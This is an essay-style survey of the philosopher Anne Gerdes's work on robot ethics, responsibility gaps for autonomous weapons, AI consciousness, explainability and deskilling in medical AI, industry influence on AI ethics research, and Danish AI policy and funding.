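Even a machine that outperformed people would sometimes make mistakes, and someone would have to answer for them. Gerdes took up this problem in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Responsibility Gaps* (2016), a paper for a conference on computing and philosophy in Ferrara. Schieman lists her among the authors who have made arguments like Robert Sparrow's, which runs roughly as follows:

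1. A just war requires that someone can properly answer for any unjustified killing.
2. Suppose an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, such as firing on soldiers who have surrendered. Its engineers didn't choose the target, and neither did the commanders who sent it.
3. Nobody can properly hold the weapon itself responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

In Moor's terms, the weapon is independent enough to excuse the people behind it but isn't a full ethical agent that could take the blame in their place.

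Step 2 has drawn the most direct criticism. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander who sends one into a crowded town, knowing that it can't reliably recognize a surrender, is reckless in the ordinary sense. The case is harder when everybody took proper care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Some philosophers would call that an accident, as they might if a well-aimed shell went astray. On that view, the responsibility gap is much narrower than Sparrow supposes, though it could still be serious for weapons whose errors nobody can predict, and it would justify strict limits on where armies use them.

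Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to an older one about responsibility. On one view, people are responsible if they have certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, whatever others think of them. On the other, which goes back to Peter Strawson, people's practices of blaming and resenting one another determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held the second view and believed in responsibility gaps.

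This is very close to the disagreement between Gerdes and the relationalists. If human practices could make a robot a moral patient, they might also make it a responsible agent, and an army could then close the responsibility gap by getting used to blaming its drones. Strawson's followers can answer that blame must also be fitting, since holding small children responsible would be absurd even if most people did it. But it is hard to explain why blaming a drone is unfitting without mentioning what the drone is like, and this gives Gerdes a better argument against relationalism than the war crime example does.

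### Practical wisdom

In a 2016 talk at Aarhus University, Gerdes considered whether a robot could have *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for the practical wisdom that lets a person see what a situation requires. In the abstract of *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, she writes that engineers might eventually build a virtuous robot with an "as if" version of this wisdom, understood as situational awareness. The robot still wouldn't count as an ethical agent, she argues, because phronesis is "presumably not computationally tractable".

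The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile. If a robot could act as a wise person would across a wide range of situations, whatever it still lacked would not be the ability to find the right response. If its imitation broke down in unfamiliar situations, tractability would be a good explanation, but then the robot wouldn't be very virtuous even in the "as if" sense.

Her later work with Øhrstrøm puts more weight on consciousness. In *Exploring LLM chatbots as potential guides to virtue ethics*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2025) revisit a thought experiment by Søren Kierkegaard, who was so disgusted by the clergy's hypocrisy that he imagined replacing priests with preaching machines. According to the abstract, they take the euthanasia debate as their case and argue that chatbots might support ethical reflection but that ethical decisions need human consciousness. A chatbot could set out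 the arguments about assisted dying for a patient's family. But Kierkegaard complained that the priests didn't live by what they preached, and a chatbot can't do that either, because it has no life to lead.

### Consciousness in silicon

If consciousness is what machines lack, the question is whether they could ever acquire it. Walther and Gerdes say no in "A Case Against the Feasibility of AI Consciousness", which Gerdes presented in Lisbon in 2025 and which appeared in the conference proceedings in 2026. They are arguing against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness whatever hardware runs them. Their abstract, in ETHICOMP's *Program for Wednesday, September 17th* (2025), suggests this argument:

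1. Consciousness is a precondition for having any experience at all. (Phenomenologists call such a condition "transcendental".)
2. It is irreducibly lived, embodied and first-personal.
3. Silicon-based systems can't have these features.
4. So consciousness can't emerge in silicon-based systems.

The conclusion needs the third premise, but the abstract doesn't state it. The first premise doesn't support the third, because the fact that experience requires consciousness doesn't settle which physical things are conscious.

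The best reply is that "embodied" can mean two things. If it means having a body that senses and acts in the world, some robots already qualify. If it means having a *lived* body, one that its owner feels from within, then the claim that silicon can't have one assumes that silicon can't be conscious, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Walther and Gerdes need to identify some further feature of living bodies that silicon can't reproduce, such as metabolism or the constant work of staying alive, and give a reason to think that consciousness depends on it.

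Turner (2020) argues that thinking has an experiential character of its own, which doesn't depend on the senses, so a conscious AI, if one is possible, plausibly wouldn't need to be embodied. This seems a weaker reply than the dilemma about "embodied", because it depends on a disputed claim about human thought and every thinker we know of has a body.

Other sceptics make weaker claims. Seth (2026), in *The case against conscious AI*, also denies that brains are computers made of meat, but concludes that there are many reasons to doubt that AI could be conscious, which is easier to defend than the claim that it is impossible. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that the question cannot currently be settled directly because there is no universally accepted scientific theory of consciousness. If Comșa is right, the evidence does not support a firm answer either way.

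If the argument worked, Gerdes could conclude that no robot made of silicon could ever be a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, and that treating one as if it had feelings would always be a pretence. Coeckelbergh could still accept both conclusions, since he never made a robot's moral standing depend on its having a mind.

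## AI ethics in design, health care and Danish policy

Much of Gerdes's later work is about how people can stay responsible for decisions influenced by AI, which hospitals and public authorities use whether or not a machine could ever be a full moral agent. She wants clinicians to help build these systems, hospitals to test them thoroughly and doctors to be able to explain what they recommend. But in 2022 she argued that this kind of work was distracting researchers from asking who holds power over the technology.

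### Bringing clinicians to the data

Machine learning systems find patterns in data, so they easily pick up its flaws. If developers use past spending on patients to measure how ill they were, and poorer patients received less care, the system will underestimate how ill those patients are. A doctor who knows the hospital might notice this sooner than a programmer.

In *A participatory data-centric approach to AI Ethics by Design*, Gerdes (2022) responds to biased and discriminatory results like these. According to the abstract, her approach refines ideas from value sensitive design, a method for designing technology around the values of the people it affects. Her references include the proposal for "datasheets for datasets", in which a dataset's creators record why and how they collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. For a set of mammograms, the creators could record which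 hospitals the images came from, who decided which ones showed cancer, and which groups of women are missing. A radiologist could then object before anyone trained a model on the images.

Getting developers to work this way is difficult. Value sensitive design combines conceptual work on the values at stake, empirical work with the people affected and technical work on the system itself. Gerdes and her colleague T. F. Frandsen reviewed almost three decades of it in 2023. *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, a conference paper by Gerdes from December 2025, cites that review for the conclusion that the method has had little impact on system development. Developers often find such frameworks too abstract and prefer purely technical tools. Gerdes thinks the greatest challenge is to get technicians and clinical experts to work together.

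Clinicians and managers also help decide whether a hospital buys a system. According to her University of Southern Denmark research profile, Gerdes took part in the project behind MAS-AI, a model for assessing AI in medical imaging, from December 2020 to October 2023. The model gives heads of department, treatment councils and purchasing organisations a common basis for their decision.

### What a doctor needs from a black box

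A doctor can inspect a simple statistical model and see how it reached its result. A large neural network has too many parameters for that, which is why people call it a black box. Developers can add a *post hoc* explanation, often by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's outputs. The explanation might be a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that mattered most, or a statement of what would have to be different for the answer to change. Such explanations are always approximate because, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out, one that fitted the black box perfectly would be the same model.

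Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making*, argues that doctors can still have good reason to rely on a black box if three conditions hold:

1. Developers have tested it on existing records.
2. The hospital has tested it on new patients in the place where doctors will use it, following the model of a randomised trial. This can include a pilot phase in which staff look at its outputs without acting on them.
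3. Where the stakes are high, doctors and patients get an explanation that is useful in their situation, even if it is incomplete.

Gerdes takes an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. A well-tested but opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. If the doctor can't explain the recommendation, the patient can't give informed consent. An explanation might show that the system gave most weight to a family history of cancer. The doctor could then check that history, and the patient could say how much risk she would accept to avoid the operation.

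The stakes are much lower in her other example, from Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg University Hospital in Copenhagen. An algorithm there looks for osteoarthritis in the knee to decide which patients get an MRI scan. It sends patients without osteoarthritis straight to the scanner and the others to further consultations, in line with Danish clinical guidelines. It can't recognise exceptions, such as a patient with osteoarthritis who has also broken a leg and needs the scan anyway, so people review its decisions. Gerdes thinks the radiologist needs to know how developers trained and tested the algorithm, that it follows the guidelines and that someone monitors it. She doesn't think anyone needs an explanation of each result.

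### Whether tested accuracy is enough

Some researchers would apply the standard of the knee example everywhere. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that, unless explainable AI improves substantially, hospitals should treat these systems as black boxes and base their trust in them only on experiments that confirm their performance. The philosopher Alex John London adds that medicine already works partly this way, since doctors use treatments without fully understanding why they work.

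Gerdes reverses London's point, arguing that if patients accept incomplete explanations from doctors, they can also accept incomplete explanations of an AI system that has passed proper tests. She also cites a Danish survey in which people ranked having a doctor responsible for treatment first, explainability second and testing for discrimination third. The survey is evidence of what patients would find legitimate, but it doesn't show that explanations improve treatment.

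The more serious problem is that an approximate explanation can be wrong about a particular patient. Suppose it attributes a recommendation to family history when the black box was responding to a mark the scanner left on the image. The explanation would sound medically sensible and make the doctor more confident in a bad recommendation. Gerdes demands explanations where the stakes are highest, which is also where misleading ones would do the most damage. Her position would be stronger if hospitals also had to test the explanations, for instance by measuring whether doctors who see them catch more of the system's errors. Rudin's solution is to build interpretable models from the start, and Gerdes agrees that the simpler of two equally accurate models is preferable.

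How much explanation is useful also depends on the setting. *To explain or not to explain* compares the consequences of adding and omitting explanations in a system that identifies cardiac arrest during emergency calls, when there is hardly time to read them. *Situativity, functionality and trust*, an interview study with people in health care, concludes that explanations must not disrupt the conversation between doctor and patient.

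Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed that patients should have a right to contest AI diagnoses, with access to information about the system's data, possible bias, accuracy and role in the decision. Gerdes welcomes the idea but doubts that someone who is taking in a diagnosis can also judge how well researchers curated a dataset. She thinks this information is more useful to the experts who assess the system.

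### Ranked treatments and lost skills

The same concern about overload leads Gerdes to defend AI systems that rank treatments before the patient sees them. Critics object that a ranking steers the patient towards the option at the top. Gerdes replies that a patient with an unordered list would have to compare the treatments in pairs, which means ten comparisons for five treatments, and that exhaustion can threaten autonomy as steering does. She wants patients to rearrange the list with their doctor according to their own values.

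This is a good argument for making the choice manageable, but it doesn't show that a ranking is the best way to do so. Any ranking reflects some view of what matters, such as valuing longer survival over fewer side effects. A system could first ask about the patient's priorities and then rank the treatments.

She is more worried about what AI will do to doctors' skills. In a randomised trial of breast screening by Kristina Lång and colleagues, AI support cut the work of reading images by 44.3 per cent. Under European guidelines, radiologists in screening programmes should read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. With the same reduction, a radiologist who reads 8,000 would read about 4,450. A hospital could keep its radiologists above the minimum by having fewer of them read the images. But if AI filtered out the simple cases, those radiologists would see fewer normal images, and Gerdes fears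 that their ability to recognise patterns would weaken.

She connects this skill to *phronesis*, the practical wisdom she had doubted robots could have, because both develop through repeated practice. The skill also matters for safety, since human oversight relies on it and AI may erode it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists at every level of experience were prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's mistakes uncritically, though very experienced ones overruled wrong suggestions more often. The evidence that AI erodes skill is still indirect. Studies link reading more mammograms to better performance, but they did not follow radiologists through years of work with AI.

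Gerdes opposes fully autonomous AI in medicine. She fears an "actuarial turn", in which hospitals sort patients by statistical risk instead of forming a judgement about each one. In 2025 she also thought that full autonomy was presumably not feasible in the near future, partly because many studies in which AI beat clinicians lacked proper validation. The lack of validation is a reason to run better trials, and it would no longer count against systems that passed them. The moral objection would remain, but would be much harder to defend if a well-tested system saved more lives without a doctor's involvement than with it.

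### Who sets the research agenda

These proposals all aim to make AI systems better, and in 2022 Gerdes argued that AI ethics was concentrating too much on that aim. Technology companies sponsor conferences and fund researchers, and she drew on Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared the industry's role in research to that of Big Tobacco. They worried that researchers come to choose questions that suit the industry, but didn't accuse individual researchers of dishonesty.

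Companies prefer ethical problems that have technical solutions. When facial recognition worked badly for women with darker skin, IBM assembled a more varied set of faces. Kate Crawford, whose criticism Gerdes adopts, objected that the new dataset still sorted people by race and into two genders. The fix also didn't address whether anyone should be classifying faces at all.

Gerdes thought the technology industry influenced even researchers it didn't pay. In 2019 two Danish foundations, Villum and Velux, offered 100 million kroner for research on strengthening democracy in a data-based society. She considered such research relevant, but also saw it as an example of other funders paying to deal with problems the technology giants had caused.

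Gerdes made a similar criticism of value sensitive design. A design team can consult homeless young people and build an information system that suits them without asking why they are homeless. She accepted that such projects do good, but thought they pay little attention to power and political conflict beyond the project. She preferred the early Scandinavian tradition of system development, in which researchers sided with workers and their unions and tried to change laws and agreements as well as software. She argued that AI ethicists should side with the people AI harms most and not treat the technology as inevitable.

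This criticism applies to Gerdes's own methods. She had published her participatory approach, rooted in value sensitive design, as recently as December 2021. She seems to have been aware that the criticism included her, since she wrote that "we" had helped the industry by framing research questions to fit a technical practice.

Gerdes partly accepted the objection that ethicists can't criticise systems they don't understand. The Abdallas had recommended separating AI ethics from computer science, but she disagreed because the field needs people who can engage with technical proposals in detail. She wanted AI ethics to have an independent agenda while still collaborating on technical work. That is reasonable, but hard to achieve when companies own so much of the data and employ so many of the experts.

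Her claim about the effect of funding also needs more evidence. A conflict of interest gives grounds for suspicion, but technical fixes may be popular because they are easier to test and publish. Comparing researchers with and without industry money would help separate the two explanations.

Value sensitive design may not have to ignore power. Gerdes acknowledged that Batya Friedman, who pioneered the method, and her colleagues had already named power as one of its great challenges. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* offers some reference points for taking power into account. But a team working for a company may find it difficult to recommend that the company have less power.

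Sven Ove Hansson had warned that activism can damage a researcher's credibility and tempt ethicists to claim expertise they lack. Gerdes agreed that researchers must respect the limits of their knowledge, but she pointed out that people who live with the effects of a system are experts too, because they know things about it that its designers don't.

### A digitalisation board and a faulty risk score

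Gerdes found examples of industry influence and careless use of technology in Denmark. The finance minister, Nicolai Wammen, set up a board to advise the government on digitalising the public sector responsibly, and chose Nana Bule, the general manager of Microsoft Denmark and Iceland, to lead it. Gerdes called this highly problematic. She didn't identify any advice that the board had skewed in Microsoft's favour, but rules about conflicts of interest are meant to apply before anyone abuses a position.

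The government's digitalisation strategy for 2022–2025 predicted that AI, chatbots and robots would take over the annual workload of 10,000 people within ten years. It also proposed using data to predict child neglect. Gerdes thought politicians were welcoming AI too uncritically, given the public sector's record of IT scandals.

One of those scandals involved EuroSCORE, a score that estimates the risk of heart surgery. From 2019 to 2021, Sundhedsplatformen, a health platform that seventeen Danish hospitals used, ran a faulty version that underestimated the risk of complications after bypass operations. As a result, 500 patients may have had surgery although they were in a higher-risk group.

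This wasn't a black box. EuroSCORE describes its own system as simple and user-friendly, and the original version came in an additive and a logistic form. The additive form adds up points for each risk factor. The logistic form turns weighted risk factors into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a risk factor, such as age, and each b is its weight. If someone enters a weight wrongly, the results can still look normal. Doctors are unlikely to notice the error from one patient's score, but a hospital could find it by comparing predicted with actual outcomes. The case therefore supports Gerdes's demand for local testing and monitoring much better than her demand for explanations. It is also better evidence about how hospitals manage software than about the dangers of machine learning.

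AI has since become a larger part of Danish policy. In February 2024 all the parties in parliament agreed on a digitalisation strategy for 2024–2027 with 29 initiatives, several of them about AI, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025).

Gerdes blamed the politicians' enthusiasm partly on industry hype. In 2022 she wrote that DeepMind's successes did not show that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that acts intelligently in unrestricted domains, was feasible. That was a fair point at the time, but by late 2026 general-purpose models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Her doubt about feasibility is now out of date, as is her description of AI as systems that match people only within restricted domains. Her argument about power doesn't depend on that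 description, though, and may matter more as the systems improve.

### The centre, the hearing and the grant

Gerdes has also taken these concerns into public debate. Her Center for AI Ethics at the University of Southern Denmark opened on 8 December 2023. Its website, *Center for AI Ethics*, presents ethical AI as a matter of society, culture and politics as well as technology. The centre also works with industry, and in June 2024 it held a meeting with Danish Life Science Cluster on who is responsible when an algorithm fails, as listed in the university's *Nyheder og events*.

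At a workshop in May 2024 she spoke about large language models in health care. In her abstract, published in the University of Southern Denmark's *AI Ethics Workshop* (2024), she lists familiar problems such as factual errors, bias and threats to privacy. She also credits open models with speeding up research and making it more transparent, which fits her wish for research that depends less on a few companies.

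Six days later, on 23 May, she spoke at a hearing on AI held by the Danish parliament's committees on business and on digitalisation and IT. The slides in Folketinget's *Høring om kunstig intelligens* (2024) give only the title of her talk, which translates as "Ethically Responsible Artificial Intelligence – The Path from Non-Critical to Critical Domains". She spoke in the session on the public sector. Speakers in the earlier session, on business, included Microsoft Denmark's chief executive, a manager from IBM and Natasha Friis Saxberg of the trade association IT-Branchen, who warned that the EU's AI rules might outlaw effective systems. Johan Busse, who chaired Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the politicians not to panic and recommended assessing the ethical consequences before developing an algorithm. Gerdes appeared as a university researcher, and neither the hearing programme nor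 her university profile lists a seat for her on an official body.

In October 2025, Gerdes won a grant from Independent Research Fund Denmark, a public funder, for the project "Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Danish Healthcare". Jessen (2025), in *New grant for research into the ethical use of AI in healthcare*, gives the amount as 3.7 million kroner. The fund's *See the 8 grants under 'Research on artificial intelligence'* lists it as 3,694,554 kroner, the smallest of the eight awards. The others range from about 6.6 to 7.2 million.

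In the project, a PhD student will interview women about AI in breast screening, researchers will study how AI affects clinicians' responsibility and judgement, and the team will develop guidelines and tools for clinicians and AI developers who work together. In Independent Research Fund Denmark's *How do we ensure that ethics and artificial intelligence go hand in hand*, Gerdes says that many such tools already exist but that the two groups struggle to find "common ground".

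Public money gives her the independence from industry that she called for in 2022, but the plan to develop tools for design teams belongs to the technical practice she criticised then. The Region of Southern Denmark planned to make AI a regular part of breast screening from the end of 2025, only weeks after she received the grant. The interviews may improve how the region uses AI, but they come too late to give patients much influence over the decision to introduce it.
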